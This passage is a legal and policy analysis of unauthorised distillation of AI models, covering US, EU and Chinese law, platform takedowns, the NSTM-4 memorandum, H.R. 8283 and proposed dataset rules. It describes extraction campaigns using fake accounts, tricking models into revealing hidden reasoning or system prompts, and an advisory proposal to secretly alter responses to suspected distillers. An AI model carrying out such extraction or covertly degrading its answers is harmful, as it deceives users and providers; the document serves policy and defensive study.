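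The closest precedent is Compulife v. Newman, decided by the Eleventh Circuit in 2020. Compulife kept a database of life insurance prices and offered individual quotes to the public on a website. A competitor used a bot to collect tens of millions of them. The court held that this could be an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, even though each quote was free to anyone, because no human visitor could have gathered so many. The trial court later found the competitor liable, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed in 2024.

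Legal Layer uses Compulife to argue that a developer who knowingly breaks an accepted ban on distillation loses the protection for reverse engineering, because the developer had only conditional access to a service, not an unrestricted product to take apart. The article acknowledges that the analogy is untested. Compulife's competitor rebuilt a database record by record, whereas training a student model to behave like its teacher is much closer to reverse engineering.

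*Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), which is mainly about using AI to analyse software, supports the other side. It finds that trade-secret law does not limit how cheap or sophisticated reverse engineering may be, and matters only when the work involves some other legal violation. If A used a real name and a valid card, the provider could point only to the breach of contract. A court seems unlikely to treat every such breach as theft.

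The provider must also identify the secret. Hidden reasoning traces could qualify because providers take steps to conceal them, but the answers can't, because the provider sells them to anyone who asks. If A tricked the model into writing out its hidden reasoning, the case would resemble OpenEvidence v. Doximity, filed in Massachusetts in 2025. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accuses a competitor of using false healthcare credentials to extract its system prompts.

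B is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained a secret improperly. A public file with an ordinary licence gives little reason to suspect that, and a cleaned and repackaged copy gives less. Publication may also end trade secret protection. In a dispute over software for decrypting DVDs, a California appeals court held in 2004 that the code was no longer a trade secret because so many people had reposted it online. The provider could write to B and C to put them on notice, but the information might be generally known by then.

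### What fake accounts add

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation. Until 2021, many courts let website owners use it against visitors who broke their terms of service. The Supreme Court ended that in Van Buren v. United States. A police officer had looked up a licence plate in return for money, but he had permission to use the database, so the Court held that misusing it was not a crime under the Act. Likewise, someone who uses a valid account for a forbidden purpose doesn't violate the Act.

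The answer can change if a banned user returns under a false name, because the provider has expressly excluded that user from the service. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. A provider that closes an account should therefore also send a clear written notice, because otherwise the user could dispute knowing about the ban.

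The plaintiff must also show a loss of at least $5,000. Spending 100 hours tracing A's accounts at $80 an hour would cost $8,000, but courts disagree about whether such costs count, and some require harm to the computers themselves. Older property claims for interference with a server have the same weakness, because requests that a provider has billed for don't damage anything.

Deception also supports other claims. Trade-secret law lists this kind of misrepresentation as improper, and the deception strengthens the access side of the contract claim. It also distinguishes a claim for unjust enrichment, which seeks to recover a benefit that someone gained unfairly, from a copyright claim. The Reddit judge relied on that distinction when she refused to treat Reddit's claim as displaced by copyright law.

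None of this applies to B or C if they took no part in the deception, since they never used the provider's computers. The law therefore helps a provider most against the person who lied to get the answers, and very little against someone who merely benefited from them.

### Europe and China

A would find it harder to escape the contract in the European Union. In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the Court of Justice held that a website could enforce contractual limits on scraping its flight data even though no copyright or database right protected the data. *Position* (2026) cites the case as evidence that private terms can restrict material that copyright law leaves free. EU trade-secret law permits reverse engineering but lets a contract forbid it. B and C still benefit from the rule that a contract binds only its parties.

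EU law also gives database makers a 15-year right that protects substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The Court of Justice held in 2004 that money spent on creating the data doesn't count. That probably excludes the cost of generating model answers, but an EU author who spent heavily on verifying them could have a claim. The author might then be able to stop others from copying the dataset even if the model provider could not.

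Chinese law may protect a provider better than its American critics expect. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image and awarded it to the user whose prompts and settings had shaped it. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses from using fraud or evading technical protections to obtain or use data that a competitor lawfully holds. Also in 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected the structure and parameters of a model that turned users' faces into comic drawings, after a rival released a nearly identical one. That case concerned a copied model, not one trained on another model's outputs, so it would be only a starting point for a claim over such training.

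An American provider would still have to persuade a Chinese court that it had suffered competitive harm in a market it refuses to serve. If it sued at home, it might win but find nothing to collect. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, thinks reaching conduct abroad through an American court would be "very challenging".

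### American developers do it too

Providers have mainly accused Chinese companies of training on their models' outputs, but some American companies have also trained on rivals' outputs. The clearest evidence came from Elon Musk's 2026 trial against OpenAI, where, Semafor reported, he admitted under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, quotes him as saying "partly" and adds his defence that using other AIs to validate one's own is "standard practice". Validation is narrower than training, so this defence doesn't fully justify the distillation he admitted. According to Legal Layer, the terms of Musk's own AI business prohibit training competing models.

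xAI had meanwhile sued OpenAI for trade-secret theft, but over recruited employees and source code. A federal judge dismissed that case for the second time in June 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports, because asking new hires about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. The ruling doesn't decide anything about outputs. It does suggest that courts will want specific misconduct and not just a rival's rapid progress.

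Other evidence is weaker. Henderson and Lemley mention a 2023 report that a prominent Google researcher had resigned because the company trained its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT's answers, which Google denied. Variant writes that the American start-up Thinking Machines distilled open Chinese models for its own model, Inkling. If the Chinese developers had trained on Claude, Thinking Machines would be in B's position, with no contract with Anthropic.

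*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is hardly neutral, since he used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused. The complaint about double standards still has some force. A provider can reasonably prioritize millions of exchanges from fake accounts over a university dataset. But if a domestic rival can admit to distillation in open court without being sued for it, smaller developers can't tell whether providers will enforce the clause generally or only threaten particular opponents with it.

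### Removal by hosting platforms

Asking Hugging Face or GitHub to remove A's file is cheaper and faster than suing. A host can act under its own terms without a court order, and those terms normally require uploaders to have the rights to what they post. But the host isn't a party to the contract between A and the provider and can't easily judge whether A broke it. According to ZURB's *The AI Legal Bill Is Coming Due*, Hugging Face also signed an open letter with Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia that defended distillation as a normal technique and distinguished it from unlawful extraction, so it would probably want at least evidence of fake accounts before voluntarily removing a dataset.

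A copyright notice puts more pressure on the host. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host avoids liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. The notice must contain:

- a signature and contact details;
- the copyrighted work and the exact location of the infringing copy;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised;
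- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender acts for the owner.

A can answer with a counter-notice. The host then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender goes to court.

A model provider can't honestly file a copyright takedown notice for answers that it has assigned to its customers and that copyright probably doesn't protect. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing may have to pay the uploader's losses. The procedure works for the human-written parts of a dataset, so forum users whose questions were copied into it have a better claim to removal than the provider whose model wrote the answers.

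Privacy is often the strongest ground for removal. If A's file contained conversations bought from a reseller, the people in them could complain under the host's rules on private information, and Europeans could also rely on data protection law. Neither complaint would depend on who owns the answers. Rules on illegal or dangerous content don't depend on ownership either, but a set of coding answers doesn't break them.

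Model providers don't seem to have asked hosting platforms to remove synthetic datasets very often. Henderson and Lemley describe a large amount of data made with OpenAI's models, including OpenOrca, which its creators published on Hugging Face in 2023. There is no widely reported case of a host removing such a dataset for breaking a provider's output restriction, so the best evidence on how removal works comes from other kinds of material.

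In March 2023 Meta sent copyright notices after the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked. GitHub disabled a popular download tool, but people kept sharing the weights by torrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. That August, a Danish anti-piracy group got the main host of Books3, a collection of more than 180,000 pirated books, to delete it, and copies again survived as torrents. In November 2024 a Hugging Face employee withdrew a dataset of one million Bluesky posts after users of the social network objected, and other people soon uploaded larger ones.

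Removing every copy is difficult even when each request usually succeeds. If a file has 20 independent copies and each request has a 90% chance of success, the chance of removing them all is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

A host can find only exact duplicates on its own site by comparing hashes. Searching for overlapping rows works better, but it still misses rewritten text and anything stored elsewhere.

Removing the dataset has some value despite the mirrors. Training scripts that load it by name stop working, newcomers are less likely to find it, and a company with a legal department may not want a copy from a torrent. Removal therefore slows casual use, as an automatic gate does, but it doesn't affect B, who already has the file and the trained model.

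The table sets out the routes, assuming US law unless it says otherwise.

| Target | Route | What the provider must prove | Likely remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Contract | A accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | Order to take the file down; small damages | Preemption, and little provable loss |
| A, using fake accounts | Computer-fraud law | A returned after a clear ban; at least $5,000 in loss | Damages and a ban on further access | Courts disagree on which losses count |
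| A, extracting hidden reasoning | Trade secrets | The reasoning was secret and A used improper means | Damages and an order not to use or disclose it | No ruling yet applies this to model outputs |
| A, B or C | Copyright | The provider owns protected text in the file | None likely for model-written answers | No human author, and rights assigned to the customer |
| B, working with A | Inducing a breach of contract | B knew of the terms and got A to break them | Damages; order to stop | Needs evidence of the arrangement |
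| B, finding the file online | Trade secrets | B had reason to know that someone took a secret improperly | Order to stop using the data | Publication may have ended the secret |
| C | Trade secrets | C knew, or had reason to know, of the improper taking | Order to stop using the model | C is two steps removed and probably knew nothing |
| Hosting platform | Complaint under its content rules | The file breaks one of the host's own rules | Removal of that copy | Output restrictions are seldom among those rules |
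| Hosting platform | Copyright notice | A good-faith claim to protected text in the file | Removal, unless A objects and nobody sues | Unavailable for most model-written text; mirrors remain |

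## Government measures against unauthorised distillation

A provider's best legal claims are against people who accepted its terms or lied to get an account. A statute passed by Congress could also cover people who never agreed to those terms, such as the buyer or host of a dataset. Most US measures of 2026 instead deal with foreign companies that query American models, and the strictest is still a bill.

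### What the executive branch has done

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation, on 23 April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) quotes the memorandum's charge that foreign entities, mostly in China, are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. The memorandum commits the administration to tell US companies who is behind the campaigns and how they work, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the actors accountable.

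NSTM-4 creates no offence or penalty. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes that NSTM-4 doesn't specify which legal powers the government would use. NSTM-4 also accepts that ordinary distillation is legitimate, including for building open-weight models.

The government then began accusing specific companies. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name), and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

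The agencies have intelligence that outsiders lack, but some of their details are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The American models listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download under the Apache licence, which puts no conditions on training with the model's outputs. The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central, but volume is weak evidence of benefit.

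The advisory recommends that US AI companies detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. The last measure repeats the mistake Anthropic made with the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, and could spoil an honest author's dataset in the same way.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to block Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In the spring, IAPS had asked for action on remote access. The rule limits access to computing power, so it could slow a large Chinese training run whatever data the developer uses.

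### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which companies may not export controlled American goods or technology without a licence. Officials have considered adding Chinese developers to the list as punishment for distillation, but Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that they had not done so as of October. Hansen (2026) was still urging them to add the developers on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

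Zhipu, one of the accused companies, is already on the list for other reasons. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) point out that Zhipu is listed and that its newest open-weight model is the most capable at cyberattacks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has identified. Anthropic counted 3.4 million Zhipu exchanges in June and July 2026, well after the listing. This shows that listing a company won't stop it from querying American models, since it can open accounts under false names. It doesn't show that the listing was useless, because nobody knows how Zhipu would have done with free access to American chips.

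The Entity List is an even worse tool for controlling datasets. It restricts only what goes to listed companies, so an American trainer could still use their data. US export rules also generally exempt freely available material, so a listed company could download a public dataset from an American host without breaking those rules.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, in the US House of Representatives on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 a week later. Just Security reported that Congress might attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, but it had not become law when Hansen called for its passage in November.

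As introduced, the bill defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs to build or improve another model.

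Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, their concentration on particular abilities, the use of coordinated accounts, and the timing of another model's development. The teacher model must have an American owner who keeps its weights private, so copying from Llama, GPT-oss or a European company's closed model would not count.

The government would have 180 days to identify the foreign entities responsible. If the bill took effect on 1 January 2027, this assessment would be due by 30 June, and a report to Congress and a guide to best practices by 30 July. The government would publish the attackers' names on a State Department website for up to five years. According to IAPS, the committee moved nearly all the State Department's duties to the Commerce Department.

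A committee of federal agencies would vote on adding entities to the Entity List, also by 30 July. Read literally, this provision covers only attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete, so it would leave out the campaigns that prompted the bill. The President could also choose to block the property of any entity that the government identified, including for past attacks.

In one example, A collected 200,000 coding answers from a model and published them, and B, a start-up, trained on the file. The bill could apply to A only if A is foreign, because it covers only foreign persons. Even then, officials would have to infer that A meant the answers for training a model. B falls outside the bill's definition, even if it is a Chinese company, because it never queried the model, unless it directed A's work. The bill imposes no duties on the platform hosting the file.

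The bill would also not cover companies that only buy finished datasets. Anthropic, for example, accuses SenseTime of training on transcripts bought from data vendors. The bill would apply to SenseTime only if officials showed that it had also extracted answers itself or had others do so.

The bill covers proxy services as "fraudulent account network providers", which it defines as foreign entities that knowingly supply accounts to people excluded by an AI provider's location rules. MiniMax, which Anthropic says secretly owned such a service, could be covered both as a supplier of accounts and as an extractor. But the definition excludes American vendors and vendors that sell only saved conversations. A developer that fears the public list would therefore have a reason to buy saved conversations instead of collecting them, which would enlarge the trade that most harms users' privacy.

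Blocking sanctions could still affect hosts and later users indirectly. If the President blocked Moonshot's property, American companies could no longer deal with Moonshot, and Hugging Face would have to decide whether hosting its files was a forbidden service. The emergency-powers law behind these sanctions exempts informational materials such as publications and films, but it is unclear whether that exemption covers a training dataset.

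### Two other proposals

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) reported on 22 October, in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that has helped open models develop.

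How NIST defines an attack could matter more than the rest of the bill. If it defines an attack as a pattern of queries, its guidance will help only providers. If the definition includes trading in the answers, NIST could also advise hosts and data buyers on how to recognise stolen transcripts. The advice would be voluntary, but large companies often adopt NIST standards, and buyers could write them into contracts.

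Section 1651 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill for 2027 covers the reverse case, models substantially derived from the outputs of listed Chinese models. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, reported on 15 October that the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee.

Section 1651 is the only one of these texts that applies to later users of model-written data, so it would depend heavily on provenance records. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 were a listed model and a company trained a tutoring model on the physics association's dataset. R1 wrote 60% of the answers by rows and 87% by tokens, which seems substantial by either count. If the company then mixed the physics data into a set ten times as large, R1's share by tokens would fall to about 8%, and it would be unclear whether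 "substantially" still applied. A company that used an unlabelled copy could not calculate the share.

| Measure | Status | Does it reach a dataset or the people who handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | In effect since 23 April 2026 | No. It concerns campaigns against American models |
| Advisory from three agencies | Published in September 2026 | No. It advises AI companies |
| Entity List | No additions over distillation as of October 2026 | Hardly. Freely published data is generally exempt |
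| Rule on remote chip access | Issued on 16 November 2026 | No. It limits computing power |
| H.R. 8283 | Passed in committee; not law in mid-November | Only a foreign author who also extracted the answers |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Proposed in October 2026 | Depends on NIST's definition; voluntary |
| Section 1651 | Passed in Senate committee by mid-October | A later user whose model derives substantially from listed models' outputs |

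### The case for sanctions

Supporters of H.R. 8283 argue that existing law can't deter state-backed companies. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, sets out the American argument clearly, although it wrongly reports the committee's vote as passage by the whole House. Prosecutors can seldom reach defendants abroad under the computer-fraud law. Trade-secret law requires proof that particular outputs produced a rival's abilities, which is very hard to show. No agency has a settled procedure for deciding that distillation has taken place, and there is no framework for coordinating with allies.

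Just Security argues that Chinese developers gain a lot from unauthorised distillation campaigns and lose very little when a provider catches them, because they can replace a closed account by opening another. On this view, only a government can impose a heavier penalty, and the President's freedom not to impose sanctions is a strength because he can offer to withhold them if a company stops and makes verifiable commitments.

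This argument is strong for direct campaigns, because private lawsuits would do little to a company with no American assets, and Anthropic's own defences might delay a rival by only weeks. The claim that the extraction is state-backed is weaker. The three agencies say only that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The House committees document state investment and subsidised computing, which support the companies generally but don't show that Beijing ordered any distillation.

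The required assessment may be the bill's most useful part. Just Security concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. Officials could combine evidence from several providers with intelligence reports and publish findings about each developer.

### The case against

According to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics object first that the bill's definition relies too much on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. A provider could widen the reach of federal sanctions by editing its terms. It is also unclear whether terms like OpenAI's, which ban training *competing* models, "specifically" prohibit training another model in the bill's sense.

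The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" also supports this objection. It covers companies in China and Russia, but also any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, wherever that person lives. A doctoral student in Nairobi who used a real, paid account to repeat the Alpaca experiment could technically qualify if the provider's terms specifically forbade it. The government would be unlikely to pursue the student, but a university's lawyers would still have to advise on what the law permits. Researchers in the United States have less to fear, but the bill never defines a "United States person", which leaves foreign students at American universities unsure of their position.

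The critics would require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic extraction. This would be a clear improvement, because it would exclude the student but still cover the campaigns in Anthropic's disclosures, which relied on thousands of fake accounts. It would also exclude a company that openly collected millions of answers under its own name, but a provider can close that company's account or sue it.

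何 also reports critics' concern that the public list could rest largely on what the accusing companies disclose. The critics want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, but the bill makes this harder by forbidding the government from publishing a provider's confidential information without permission. The bill also sets no standard of proof for the list and no procedure for challenging an entry. If the evidence is a watermark test, the accused company can't repeat it without the provider's key.

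Antitrust law forbids rivals from colluding, and Just Security cites a report that American developers share little information about distillation because they don't know what the law lets them exchange. It proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like they did for cybersecurity in 2014, when they stated that properly designed sharing of threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. Congress could then make the protection permanent, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015.

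That proposal is reasonable for technical signs, such as the addresses and payment patterns of a network of fake accounts, but it would be risky for customer names. If one provider wrongly marked a start-up as a distiller and the others followed, an honest company could lose access to every leading model. H.R. 8283 creates a channel for reporting to the government but doesn't deal with antitrust. IAPS recommends that the government first study the legal barriers and then design any exemption to protect competition and privacy.

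Sanctions might also hurt Americans more than their targets. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news site's summary of the House report, reports that Anysphere built its main Cursor model on a Moonshot base model. DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, and that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for such companies and burden cloud services with extra checks on customers. It therefore recommends licences and transition periods.

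Sanctions on six companies would have limited effect abroad. Just Security cites research on how other Chinese laboratories adopt the extracted abilities through published techniques and open-weight models. The sanctions would not reach these laboratories. They would not reach datasets either, which move even more easily than models.

### China's response

China has rejected every accusation. Its first direct reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), followed the charges against Moonshot in July. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the reply, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

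The ministry answered the September advisory within a day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the charges groundless and without legal basis, and accused Washington of politicising a normal technical and commercial matter. The ministry also threatened to retaliate against any measures that use the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

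The ministry's denial does not address the detailed evidence about accounts and payments. Its objection to the legal basis is stronger, because no American statute defines distillation as an offence and no court has ruled that collecting a model's answers in breach of its terms of service is theft. A narrow statute would make the accusations harder to dismiss, but it would not remove the threat of retaliation, which policy staff should weigh when considering sanctions. A small country that joined the sanctions would have more to lose than the United States.

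### What a rule on datasets would need

A rule aimed at datasets themselves could close the gap that lets buyers and resellers escape. The House committees have noticed part of the problem, finding that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Bot Mutiny cites a Forbes figure of about $500 million a year for sales by American data-labelling firms, which the committees treat as reported but not confirmed. Much of this material is probably human work that the firms may lawfully sell, so a rule would have to separate it from stolen model outputs.

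Lawmakers would have to choose between regulating a dataset for its origin and regulating it for its effects. A definition by origin might cover model outputs obtained through account fraud and then supplied to others for training. This would protect providers' investment, but it would treat poems from a fake account as seriously as expert answers about malware. A definition by effect would cover data that gives a student model a dangerous ability, regardless of who wrote it or how they obtained it. This would protect the public, and it would apply equally to data from an open-weight teacher. The current bills mix the two aims by citing national security while defining the offence through providers' terms. A separate rule for each aim would be clearer.

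A rule on origin needs a minimum size, or it would cover anyone who shares a few answers. A threshold of 100,000 examples would cover a dataset as large as the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models, but exempt one the size of Alpaca. It would also exempt the 1,000 traces used to fine-tune s1, despite their large effect. A seller could avoid the threshold by splitting a million examples into eleven files, so the rule would have to apply to the total that one seller supplies from one teacher model in a year.

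The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also classed a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The legislature has since amended the Act. Cost is a poor measure of how dangerous a dataset is, because Alpaca's training data cost less than $500 and a dataset of the same size could contain answers that are far more dangerous.

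A rule based on a dataset's effects would need a threshold for marginal gain, which would be hard to apply because test scores vary by chance. If the threshold were 5 points on a 500-task test of hazardous capabilities, with a standard error of about 3 points, a dataset that adds nothing would exceed it about 5% of the time. Officials who tested 1,000 such datasets would wrongly flag about 48. Retesting those on new tasks would leave two or three. But requiring a dataset to exceed the threshold on both tests would flag one with a true gain of exactly 5 points only a quarter of the time, compared with about 91% for one with a true gain of 10. Such a rule could reliably catch only large gains, though these matter most.

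Commercial sellers are a better target for regulation than the people who query the model or the sites that host the datasets, because sellers choose their sources, write contracts and know their customers. The person who queried the model knows the most about the data but is often abroad and has a reason to lie. A host is easy to reach but knows little about the 1.5 million datasets on its site. The simplest change to H.R. 8283 would extend its definition of an account network provider to anyone who knowingly sells outputs obtained through such accounts, including American sellers.

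Large buyers should also have to ask where the data came from, and the "reason to know" test from trade-secret law would suit this duty. A developer who buys ten million conversations from a vendor that won't explain how it recruited the users has reason to know that the data was improperly obtained, while a student who downloads a labelled file from Hugging Face does not. Hosts could be required to act only after receiving specific evidence, and uploaders could have a right of appeal. Free publication deserves more protection than sale because researchers depend on it and an American court might treat a ban on publishing text as a restriction on speech.

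A watermark is much easier to detect in a dataset than in a student model, because the dataset contains the marked text. A provider could also compare the dataset's rows with its logs. Either test can show that Claude wrote the answers, but not that the seller got them by fraud. To establish fraud, officials would need records that link each batch to an account, a date, the terms that applied and the users' consent. The provider could confirm or dispute the account details from its logs, and an independent auditor could settle disagreements without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

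Sellers could still rewrite the text or forge the records. Penalties for false records would deter an American vendor with a business to lose, but a Chinese vendor selling to a Chinese developer would have little reason to keep any records. Officials could respond to that sale only with sanctions, and only if they learned of it, perhaps from a former employee or a user whose conversations the vendor had sold.
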